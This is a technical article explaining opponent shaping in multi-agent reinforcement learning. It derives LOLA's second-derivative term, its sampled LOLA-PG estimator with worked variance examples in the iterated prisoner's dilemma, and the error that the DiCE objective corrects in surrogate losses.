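# Higher-order policy-gradient estimation for opponent shaping and the DiCE estimator

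## Why shaping a learning opponent needs a second derivative

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent considers how another agent's behaviour will change as that agent learns, and chooses its own updates to steer that change. "Opponent" means only the other learning agent, and the two may have plenty to gain from each other. Opponent shaping is of most interest in general-sum games, where the players' interests partly overlap. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that agents that learn selfishly in these games often end up with poor results for everyone. Shaping is one remedy, though it can also be used to exploit a learner.

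*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) gave the idea its present form, the rule now known as LOLA. A LOLA agent differentiates through its opponent's next learning step. That step already contains a first derivative, so the agent needs a second derivative, which nobody can write in closed form for most games.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every situation, or *state*. Its *parameters*, written $\theta$, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. There are five of them in the smallest game below, and in larger games they are the weights of a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of states, actions and rewards from one episode of play between two agents. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards along the trajectory, with the reward $t$ rounds ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ a little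 below 1. An agent's expected return, or *value*, is its average return over all the trajectories that chance and the two policies might produce, written $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1 and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 2. Each value depends on both agents' parameters.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1. If both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The other player's cooperation therefore raises your payoff by 2, while your own lowers it by 1. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use the same payoffs and give the general condition that a player's payoff must be highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and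 cooperating against a defector. The repeated game also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player more than one round of exploiting and one of being exploited (here −2 against −3), so that players do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

When the game is played once, its only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. One of them is *tit-for-tat*, in which each player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, while two players who always defect average −2. Someone who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then returns to cooperating gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the next round counts for less than half as much as the current one. Lerer and Peysakhovich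 (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, add that the strategy allows cooperation to resume after an accidental defection and is easy to explain to a partner.

The Coin Game puts the dilemma on a grid where players move, instead of in a payoff table. Two players, one red and one blue, walk around a 5×5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both pick up every coin they can, each takes half the coins on average and so earns half a point per coin. Each also loses 2 points on the quarter of coins that are its own colour and go to the other player, so its average score is zero. If both leave the other's coins alone, neither loses any points.

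The payoffs in this game are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one pair of policies to maximise the joint score and another pair selfishly, then played them against each other. Their summary scores imply about 68 points each when both cooperate and 2 each when both grab. When only one grabs, the grabber gets about 109 and the cooperator about −56. Later experiments often use a smaller board. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses a 3×3 grid with one coin at a time, alternating in colour.

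### From the naive learner to LOLA

A *naive learner* treats the other agent's policy as fixed. At each update it moves its parameters a small step in the direction that most increases its own value:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\nabla_1$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each of agent 1's parameters, and $\delta$ is the step size.

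Naive learners do badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both agents start by cooperating half the time in every state, neither one's behaviour depends on what the other has done. Defecting therefore gains a point now without reducing later rewards, so both gradients point towards defection in every state. Foerster and colleagues report an average reward of −1.98 per round across 50 training runs with pairs of naive learners.

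What LOLA changes is the quantity that the agent maximises. The shaper looks at its value *after* the opponent's next learning step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

with $\eta$ the opponent's step size. The opponent's gradient depends on how agent 1 plays, so $\Delta\theta^2$ is itself a function of $\theta^1$, and agent 1 can influence it.

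For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (the straight-line approximation to the function) turns the objective into $V^1 + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_2 V^1$. Differentiating that with respect to $\theta^1$ by the product rule gives three terms, which Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, write out in full. In the notation used here they are

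$$\nabla_1 V^1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2)\,\nabla_2 V^1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^1)\,\nabla_2 V^2$$

where $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V$ is a matrix with a row for each of agent 1's parameters and a column for each of agent 2's. The leading term is just the naive gradient. The term with $V^2$ inside the matrix appears because the opponent's step depends on $\theta^1$. The last one appears because $\nabla_2 V^1$, the worth to agent 1 of a change in the opponent, depends on $\theta^1$ as well. Foerster and colleagues dropped that last dependence, on the ground that LOLA is about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and left the effect of keeping it to future work. So the 2017 update reads

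$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2)\,\nabla_2 V^1$$

Opponent shaping depends on the matrix of mixed second derivatives, $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2$. The gradient $\nabla_2 V^2$ is the direction in which you are about to learn, and differentiating it by my parameters shows how a change in my policy alters that direction. Multiplying the result by $\nabla_2 V^1$, which measures how a change in your policy affects my return, gives the direction in which I can move so that you learn something I like. First derivatives alone give the direction you are heading in now, but not how it would change if I behaved differently.

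A cut-down version of the prisoner's dilemma makes the term concrete. Let the opponent cooperate with probability $q$ in every round regardless of history. Let the shaper cooperate with probability $a$ after the opponent has cooperated and $b$ after it has defected. Over long play the shaper then cooperates in a fraction $p = qa + (1-q)b$ of rounds, and the average rewards per round are

$$V^1 = -2 + 2q - p, \qquad V^2 = -2 + 2p - q$$

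The opponent's gradient is $\partial V^2/\partial q = 2(a-b) - 1$. If the shaper ignores what the opponent does ($a=b$), the gradient is $-1$ and the opponent learns to defect. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than $1/2$, the gradient is positive and the opponent learns to cooperate. The mixed second derivatives are the slopes of this gradient, $+2$ in $a$ and $-2$ in $b$.

When $a$, $b$ and $q$ all start at one half, the shaper's naive gradient is −½ in both $a$ and $b$, so it drifts towards always defecting. The shaper's return increases with the opponent's cooperation at a rate of $\partial V^1/\partial q = 2-(a-b) = 2$, so LOLA's extra term is $+4\eta$ on $a$ and $-4\eta$ on $b$. Once $\eta$ is above ⅛, the shaper learns tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. It learns this while maximizing only its own return, because LOLA's extra term includes a matrix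 of second derivatives.

| Rule | Push on $a$ | Push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −½ | −½ |
| LookAhead | −½ + η | −½ − η |
| LOLA, 2017 form | −½ + 4η | −½ − 4η |
| LOLA with the dropped term restored | −½ + 5η | −½ − 5η |

Zhang and Lesser proposed the rule in the table's second row in 2010, and Letcher and colleagues later named it LookAhead. The agent predicts the opponent's step but assumes its own choices cannot change it. Of the two terms, LookAhead therefore keeps only the one that LOLA dropped. That term also contains a mixed second derivative, but of the agent's *own* value. Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the small game may explain why. There, LookAhead's extra push on $a$ is $\eta(1-2(a-b))$, which vanishes at exactly the point where the shaper reciprocates strongly enough to reverse the direction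 of the opponent's learning. LOLA's extra push is $2\eta(2-(a-b))$, which never falls below $2\eta$.

There is also a way to skip the Taylor expansion. One can take the opponent's step, plug the new parameters $\theta^{2\prime} = \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2$ into $V^1$, and differentiate the whole thing by $\theta^1$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_1 V^1(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime}) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)\,\nabla_2 V^1(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime})$$

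with the first gradient taken at fixed $\theta^{2\prime}$. Nothing gets dropped here, and the only second derivative left is the opponent's. (In the small game $V^1$ is a straight line in $q$, so the result matches the table's last row.) Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this "exact LOLA" and the expanded version "Taylor LOLA". The label is a little unlucky, because Foerster and colleagues had already used "exact" for something else, namely LOLA with true derivatives in place of sampled ones. Zhao and colleagues report that direct differentiation generally gave them better and more consistent results and was easier to implement. Later methods mostly build on it.

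Both forms require the shaper to know the opponent's parameters, its payoffs, and how it learns. The shaper must also assume a value for $\eta$, which Willi and colleagues call the look-ahead rate, and they note that it may differ from the opponent's actual learning rate. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. A shaper could instead assume that its opponent is a LOLA agent, but this requires third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from doing so in the exact prisoner's dilemma, where an agent using this higher-order rule against a LOLA agent averaged −1.17 per round, while plain LOLA would have earned −1.04.

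### When the value has a formula

The prisoner's dilemma results above used no sampling. They rely on each agent remembering only the previous round, which leaves five states: the opening move and the four possible outcomes of the last round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with agent 1's action first). A policy is then five probabilities of cooperating, one per state.

Write $p_0$ for the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round. In any later round, if agent 1 cooperates with probability $x$ and agent 2 with probability $y$ in the current state, the next outcome is CC, CD, DC or DD with probabilities

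$$xy,\quad x(1-y),\quad (1-x)y,\quad (1-x)(1-y)$$

Stacking these rows for the four states gives a 4×4 transition matrix $P$. Agent 1's rewards form the vector $r^1 = (-1,-3,0,-2)$ and agent 2's the vector $r^2 = (-1,0,-3,-2)$. The expected reward $t$ rounds after the opening is $p_0^{\top}P^t r$, and the discounted sum over all rounds is a geometric series:

$$V^i = p_0^{\top}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P^t\Big) r^i = p_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P)^{-1} r^i$$

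The series converges because $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.96$, two tit-for-tat players each have a value of −25, and two permanent defectors each have a value of −50. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ converts these to per-round values of −1 and −2.

Every entry of $P$ is a simple product of the ten probabilities, and the inverse of a matrix is a smooth function of its entries. Standard software can therefore differentiate $V^1$ and $V^2$ any number of times, and the mixed second derivative is exact to machine precision. With these derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues learned play consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of runs and averaged −1.06 per round. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who averaged −1.99 in the same comparison.

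So the idea works when the derivatives are right. When a sampled version of LOLA fails, noise in the derivatives is therefore one of several possible causes. Zhao and colleagues gave LOLA exact derivatives in the one-round-memory game but represented the policies with neural networks, and it failed to find tit-for-tat at the settings where cooperation was rewarded least.

### Why most games leave only sampling

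The formula requires the matrix $P$, which can be computed only if the environment's rules are known as probabilities. An agent that can only act and observe the results does not know these probabilities. Even when they are known, long memory makes the formula hard to use, because a policy that looks back $K$ rounds in the prisoner's dilemma can face $4^K$ different histories, more than a million at ten rounds. For policies that condition on the whole history, Zhao and colleagues had to use neural networks and sampled play.

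A neural network that reads only the last round still produces just five probabilities, so the matrix formula still applies. In the Coin Game, the difficulty comes from the players' need for memory. The 3×3 version has at most 9 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 1,458 arrangements of two players and a coloured coin, which a computer could easily enumerate. But Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that an agent without memory cannot sustain cooperation in this game, since the board doesn't show who took whose coins earlier. Agents need memory to reciprocate, and they usually get it from a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has seen. With such policies, the value no longer has a closed form. It has none in most other games either, as *Best Response Shaping* (2024) notes in explaining why LOLA's designers turned to sampled play.

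First derivatives have a well-known remedy. Let $R(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$ and $p(\tau;\theta)$ the probability of that trajectory. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p(\tau;\theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau;\theta)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big(R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau;\theta)\big)$$

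The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, so an agent can estimate it by playing some episodes and averaging. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, list the names for this estimator in different fields: score-function estimator, likelihood-ratio method, REINFORCE. It is so useful in reinforcement learning because the environment's unknown transition probabilities drop out. The probability of a trajectory is a product of these transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. This leaves the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the agent's own actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$. Each term is the *score* of one action.

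An estimate made this way is random. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value, and its *variance* is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average. Averaging over $N$ independent trajectories divides the variance by $N$ but leaves the bias unchanged. The score-function estimate is unbiased if the policy meets mild smoothness conditions, but its variance can be very large.

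One round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how noisy a score-function gradient estimate can be. If the opponent always defects, the agent receives −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so the true derivative of its expected reward with respect to the probability of cooperating is −1. When that probability is ½, the score is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. The estimator multiplies the reward by the score, so a single sample is either −3 × 2 = −6 or −2 × (−2) = +4. These average to −1, but each is 5 away from it, and on average half the samples have the wrong sign. The variance is 25, so even with one move and one parameter, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 2,500 samples.

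Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the reward can reduce the variance. Here, a baseline of −2.5 makes both samples exactly −1, so the variance is zero. The probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1 for any $\theta$, and the derivative of 1 is 0, so the score averages to zero and the baseline does not change the mean. In real games, a baseline rarely removes all the variance. Mohamed and colleagues show that when the return is a sum of many terms, the variance can grow with the square of their number, so it can be very high in long episodes.

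LOLA needs more than this formula provides because the shaper must also estimate the mixed second derivative and multiply it by another estimated gradient. Foerster and colleagues derived a sampled form of the mixed derivative by hand in the original LOLA paper, and the DiCE estimator of 2018 made it possible to compute such derivatives by automatic differentiation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still lists high-variance higher-order derivatives among LOLA's main limitations.

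## The first sampled estimator, derived by hand for LOLA

Differentiating the usual sampled estimate of the opponent's gradient by the shaper's parameters always gives zero, so it can't be used to estimate the mixed second derivative. The estimate multiplies the opponent's scores, which depend only on $\theta^2$, by sampled rewards, which are fixed numbers. The shaper's parameters influenced which trajectories were sampled, but they don't appear in the expression. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to the ordinary policy-gradient step, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment. For LOLA, the researchers had to add the missing dependence by hand, and they called the resulting estimator LOLA-PG, for "policy gradient".

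### Deriving the formula

Write $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ for the two agents' actions in round $t$. The opponent's value is a sum over all possible trajectories, $V^2 = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,R^2(\tau)$, and the probability of a trajectory is a product:

$$p(\tau) = c(\tau)\,\prod_{t}\pi^1(a^1_t\mid s_t)\,\prod_{t}\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t)$$

where $c(\tau)$ collects the environment's own probabilities. Let $S^1$ be the sum of the shaper's scores along the trajectory and $S^2$ the sum of the opponent's.

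Differentiating by $\theta^2$ affects only the opponent's factors. By the same step as in the ordinary score-function estimator, each term $p\,R^2$ becomes $p\,R^2\,S^2$. Now differentiate by $\theta^1$. The product rule could in principle give three terms, one each for $p$, $R^2$ and $S^2$. But the return of a given trajectory is a fixed number, and $S^2$ contains only the opponent's parameters, so two of the three are zero. Differentiating $p$ gives $p\,S^1$, and therefore

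$$\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[R^2(\tau)\;S^1\,(S^2)^{\top}\big]$$

This depends on two assumptions. First, the agents have separate parameters. If they shared a network, changing the shaper's parameters would also change the opponent's scores, and the derivative of $S^2$ would no longer vanish. Second, the agents draw their actions independently given the state, so the log-probability of a pair of actions is a sum of two terms, each depending on only one agent's parameters. If a shared coin flip coordinated their actions, the joint probability would not split this way, and its logarithm could have a nonzero mixed derivative. The opponent can still react to the shaper's past actions, because those actions are part of the state.

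The second derivative of a single agent's own value has an extra term, because both derivatives are taken with respect to the same parameters. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and Yang, 2025) gives the formula, which has a product of score sums like the one above plus the second derivative of the log-probabilities. This last term drops out for two separate agents.

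One more step makes the estimator much less noisy. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so the expected reward in round $t$ depends only on the probabilities of play up to round $t$. Applying the derivation to each reward separately, on the record up to that point, gives the formula that Foerster and colleagues used:

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\left(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\right)\left(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_2\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

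The estimator multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by both the sum of the shaper's scores and the sum of the opponent's scores up to that time step. The whole-return version has the same mean but also includes the scores of later actions, which average to zero whatever has already happened and so only add noise.

The amount of noise depends on the length of the episode. Sun and colleagues compare their formula, which stops both score sums at the current reward, with an earlier one in which one of the sums runs to the end of the episode. Their bound on the size of a single estimate grows in proportion to the episode's length for the earlier formula, but discounting keeps the bound fixed for theirs, however long the episode lasts. They present their formula as new for the single-agent case in 2025, though the LOLA formula had already stopped both sums at the current reward for two agents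 in 2017.

The estimator is close to what statisticians call an interaction effect. Multiplying rewards by one agent's score sum measures whether rewards were higher when that agent favored certain actions. Using the product of both agents' score sums instead measures whether this effect depends on which actions the other agent favored, which an agent needs to know to shape its opponent.

LOLA only needs the product of the matrix and the vector $\nabla_2V^1$, so it can avoid building the matrix itself, which would have 100 million entries for two policies with 10,000 parameters each. The dot product of $\nabla_2V^1$ and the opponent's score sum is a single number, which is then multiplied by the shaper's score sum.

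### A two-round example

We can see what the estimator does in a game small enough to list every trajectory. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for two rounds, without discounting. In round one, agent 1 (the shaper) defects, and agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$. In round two, agent 2 defects. If agent 2 cooperated in round one, agent 1 rewards it by cooperating with probability $p$; otherwise, agent 1 defects.

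If agent 2 opens with cooperation, it gets −3 at once and then either 0 (with probability $p$) or −2, which averages to $-5+2p$ in total. If it opens with defection, it gets −2 twice. Its value is

$$V^2 = q(-5+2p) + (1-q)(-4) = -4 + q(2p-1)$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $2p-1$, so opening with cooperation is beneficial only if agent 1 rewards it more than half the time. Differentiating this with respect to $p$ gives 2.

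Policy parameters can usually take any real value, so let each probability be a logistic function of one parameter, $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $q = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The slope of a logistic function is $p(1-p)$, which is ¼ when $p=½$. At $p=q=½$, the mixed derivative with respect to $x$ and $y$ is therefore 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.125. Agent 2's own gradient is zero at this point, but a small change in agent 1's parameter would make it nonzero.

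For a logistic parameter at one half, the score is +½ when the agent cooperates and −½ when it defects. Moves that an agent makes with certainty have a score of zero. There are only three possible trajectories:

| What happens | Probability | Agent 2's rewards | Product of the two scores | Estimate from whole return | Estimate with trimmed sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cooperates, then 1 cooperates | ¼ | −3, 0 | +¼ | −0.75 | 0 |
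| 2 cooperates, then 1 defects | ¼ | −3, −2 | −¼ | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 defects, then 1 defects | ½ | −2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-return estimate averages (−0.75 + 1.25)/4 = 0.125, the correct value. Its mean square is (0.5625 + 1.5625)/4 = 0.53125, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.015625, leaves a variance of 0.515625. The standard deviation is about 0.72, nearly six times the quantity the shaper is estimating.

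With trimmed sums, the round-one reward contributes nothing, since agent 1 has not yet made a choice that depends on its parameter. Only the round-two reward counts, and only one trajectory has both a nonzero round-two reward and a nonzero product of scores. The mean is again 0.5/4 = 0.125. The mean square is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so the variance is 0.0625 − 0.015625 = 0.046875, which is 11 times smaller than without trimming. Trimming removed the round-one reward of −3, which had contributed −0.75 to the first trajectory and +0.75 to the second. Those contributions cancel on average, but they add noise to any batch that contains more of one trajectory than the other.

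The number of trajectories needed for a standard error of 0.0625, half the signal, is the variance divided by 0.0625². This is 132 with the whole return and 12 with trimmed sums. Even 12 is a lot for a game with two uncertain moves and one parameter on each side.

Longer games are worse. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time regardless of history, with one logistic parameter each, and every round pays agent 2 a flat −1. All the derivatives are zero, so anything the estimators return is noise. Going from 10 rounds to 20 multiplies the variance of agent 2's gradient estimate by about 7.5, and that of the mixed derivative by about 14.5, even with trimmed sums. (Subtracting a baseline of −1 would remove all the noise, but only because every reward here is the same.)

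### The full update

The LOLA-PG update replaces every derivative in the 2017 rule with an estimate. Marking estimates with hats, it is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\widehat{\nabla_1V^1} + \delta\eta\;\widehat{\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2}\;\widehat{\nabla_2V^1}$$

Foerster and colleagues subtract a baseline in their formula for first derivatives but not in their formula for the mixed derivative. The shaper still needs the opponent's parameters, now to compute the opponent's scores. In the iterated games, the agents had access to these parameters.

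The mixed-derivative estimate is unbiased, but the shaping term multiplies it by an estimate of $\nabla_2V^1$. If both estimates come from the same trajectories, their errors are correlated and the product is biased. In the two-round game, the mixed derivative is 0.125 and $\nabla_2V^1$ is 0.375, so the true product is about 0.047. The only trajectory with a nonzero mixed-derivative estimate (+0.5) gives −1 as its estimate of $\nabla_2V^1$. A shaper that used one trajectory for both factors would therefore average ¼ × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.125, which has the wrong sign.

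With $N$ trajectories the average is about $0.047 - 0.172/N$. The bias of $-0.172/N$ almost cancels the term at $N=4$ and is less than 0.1% of its size at $N=4{,}000$. Estimating the two factors from separate batches would remove the bias, but each batch would be half the size for the same total number of trajectories.

### Exact and sampled derivatives in the iterated games

Foerster and colleagues tested both versions of LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on repeated matching pennies. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads or tails, and agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose at random with equal odds. In both games, the agents remembered only the previous round.

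In the sampled version, agents played 4,000 episodes in parallel with fixed policies, then updated the policies with a step size of 0.005. Each agent trained a critic, a second model that predicts returns, to reduce variance. The discount factor was 0.96 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.9 in matching pennies, where the lower value made learning more stable. The results below come from the end of 50 training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

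| Pair of agents | Tit-for-tat, prisoner's dilemma | Reward per round, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies | Reward per round, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| LOLA-PG, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

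LOLA-PG works in these games, at least with batches this large. Its payoff rises most of the way from the mutual defection level (−2) to the mutual cooperation level (−1), while naive learners stay at mutual defection whether their gradients are exact or sampled.

The tit-for-tat percentages are hard to interpret. They don't seem to be shares of runs, since 66.4% of 50 runs is 33.2 runs. And if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, the average reward for naive pairs could not have been as low as −1.98. Foerster and colleagues describe the figure only as the probability of playing tit-for-tat. It may count states instead. Two permanent defectors both act as tit-for-tat requires in exactly one of the five states, the one that follows mutual defection, which would give 20%. This doesn't fit perfectly either, since 81.0% of the 250 combinations of run and state is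 not a whole number. The percentages are probably best taken as a rough measure of how close the learned policies came to tit-for-tat.

The evidence for a difference in rewards is stronger. If the standard deviations are across runs, the standard errors are about 0.03 for exact LOLA and 0.05 for LOLA-PG, so the gap of 0.11 is about two standard errors of the difference. The gap is probably real, but 50 runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

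The spread also hints that a minority of LOLA-PG runs failed badly, rather than every run doing slightly worse. If 17% of runs had ended in full defection and the rest in full cooperation, the average would be −1.17 and the standard deviation 0.38, which is close to the reported 0.34.

### What explains the gap

Several explanations can be ruled out. The agents knew each other's parameters, so errors in modelling the opponent played no part. They played the same five-state game, so memory and large networks didn't matter either. The formula for the mixed derivative is also correct on average.

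The comparison doesn't isolate noise as the cause, though it is the obvious candidate. The sampled runs estimated all three derivatives, so any harm from noise could have come through the first derivatives as well as the mixed one. The sampled episodes were also finite, while the exact value covers an infinitely long game. Step sizes may have differed too. The sampled agents used 0.005, while the only step size Foerster and colleagues give for exact learning is 0.5, in a separate experiment.

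The naive learners are not a very useful comparison here. Sampling did not worsen their results in the prisoner's dilemma, but their gradients push towards defection almost everywhere, so even noisy estimates lead them to defect. In matching pennies, sampled naive learners were closer to equilibrium than exact ones, a reminder that the two set-ups differ in more than the accuracy of their derivatives.

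Changing only the batch size would have been a better test, because batches of 40,000 should have narrowed the gap if noise caused it. The 2017 experiments used a single batch size, but later evidence from smaller batches points to noise. In the DiCE paper, Foerster and colleagues ran the original LOLA with batches of 64, which makes standard errors about eight times larger than with 4,000, and found no stable learning. Noise can therefore prevent LOLA-PG from learning stably, but it is still unclear how much of the difference between −1.06 and −1.17 it explains.

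OpenAI's announcement of LOLA, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), lists among the method's drawbacks that it works best with large batches and complete episodes, which reduce variance but take a lot of memory and computing power.

### Why third derivatives stayed exact

A shaper that expects its opponent to use LOLA needs third derivatives, taken twice with respect to its own parameters and once with respect to the opponent's. Foerster and colleagues computed these only where the value has a closed-form expression, because sampled estimates typically have too much variance.

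As the derivation above shows, the extra variance comes from each reward now multiplying three score sums. In the game with a flat reward of −1, going from 10 rounds to 20 multiplies the variance of such an estimate by about 31, compared with 14.5 for the mixed second derivative. The formula is also longer. Because the shaper's parameters appear twice, it contains the second derivative of the shaper's log-probabilities, as it does for a single agent, and someone has to derive and program this additional term.

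The exact experiments gave little reason to take on this work. The higher-order agent gained nothing against a LOLA agent, and against a naive learner it averaged −1.46 per round, worse than plain LOLA's −1.28. However, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the higher-order LOLA that Willi and colleagues introduced in 2022 can reliably shape other LOLA agents, though it does not always converge.

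## The DiCE objective and why it can be differentiated repeatedly

Most researchers compute derivatives with libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which record each arithmetic operation in a program and apply the chain rule to the record. This technique is called automatic differentiation. The gradient is also computed by arithmetic operations, so the libraries can differentiate it again. Researchers could therefore implement LOLA without a hand derivation by having the library differentiate an expression for the opponent's return once by each agent's parameters. This requires an expression with the correct second derivatives, and the one that most reinforcement learning programs use for first derivatives gives the wrong ones. DiCE replaces it with an expression whose derivatives are correct, on average, at every order.

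An automatic differentiation library cannot differentiate through a randomly sampled action, because the action is a plain number, such as 1 for cooperation, and no arithmetic operations connect it to $\theta$. Programmers therefore give the library a surrogate objective, an expression whose derivative is the score-function estimate.

### The surrogate loss

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave a general method for constructing the stand-in. A *stochastic computation graph* represents a calculation as nodes connected by arrows, with no loops. Each node is an input, such as a policy's parameters; an ordinary function of the nodes that point to it; or a random draw, such as an action, whose probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. Some nodes count as costs (in a game, rewards). One node influences another if a path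 of arrows leads from the first to the second. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from both agents' parameters to their actions, and from the actions to that round's rewards and to the next state.

The recipe turns such a graph into a *surrogate loss*:

$$\mathrm{SL} = \sum_{w}\log p(w)\,\hat Q_w + \sum_{c} c$$

Here $w$ runs over the random draws, $c$ runs over the costs, and $\hat Q_w$ is the sum of the costs that $w$ influences. The hat means the program treats this sum as a fixed number. For a single agent with ordinary rewards, the surrogate loss is the log-probability of each action times the discounted rewards that came after it, and its derivative is the usual policy-gradient estimate. The last sum affects the derivative only if a cost contains $\theta$ directly.

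Without the hat, the product rule would add a term $\log p\,\nabla Q$, which is not part of the score-function estimate. But the hat also removes any dependence of $Q$ on $\theta$. Schulman and colleagues note that a gradient estimator is itself a stochastic computation graph, so it can be differentiated again to estimate second derivatives. In the DiCE paper, Foerster and colleagues show that with the hats in place, this can give incorrect estimates. They trace the error to the last line of the 2015 proof, which replaces the cost function with a sampled number.

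Their example is a biased coin. Let $x$ be 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and let the payoff $f$ be $1-\theta$ when $x=1$ and $1+\theta$ when $x=0$. The expected payoff is

$$\mathcal L = \theta(1-\theta) + (1-\theta)(1+\theta) = 1 + \theta - 2\theta^2$$

so the first derivative is $1-4\theta$ and the second is −4.

Write $s$ for the score, which is $1/\theta$ when $x=1$ and $-1/(1-\theta)$ when $x=0$. The correct estimate of the first derivative is $g = fs + f'$. Applying the same rule to $g$ gives $gs + g'$, which works out as

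$$f\,(s^2 + s') + 2f's + f''$$

For a coin, $s^2+s'$ and $f''$ are both zero for either outcome, which leaves only $2f's$. This term is $-2/\theta$ for one outcome and $-2/(1-\theta)$ for the other, so its average is −4. One copy of $f's$ comes from multiplying $g$ by the score, and the other comes from differentiating the $f$ inside $g$. The surrogate loss treats that $f$ as a constant, so it omits the second copy, and applying the recipe a second time gives −2 instead of −4.

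The error matters to any optimiser that uses second derivatives. Newton's method divides the first derivative by the second to decide how far to move. With the correct second derivative, −4, it reaches the maximum at $\theta=1/4$ in one step from any starting point. With the incorrect value, −2, every step is twice as long as it should be, so an optimiser that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.1, then back to 0.4, and keeps alternating between the two.

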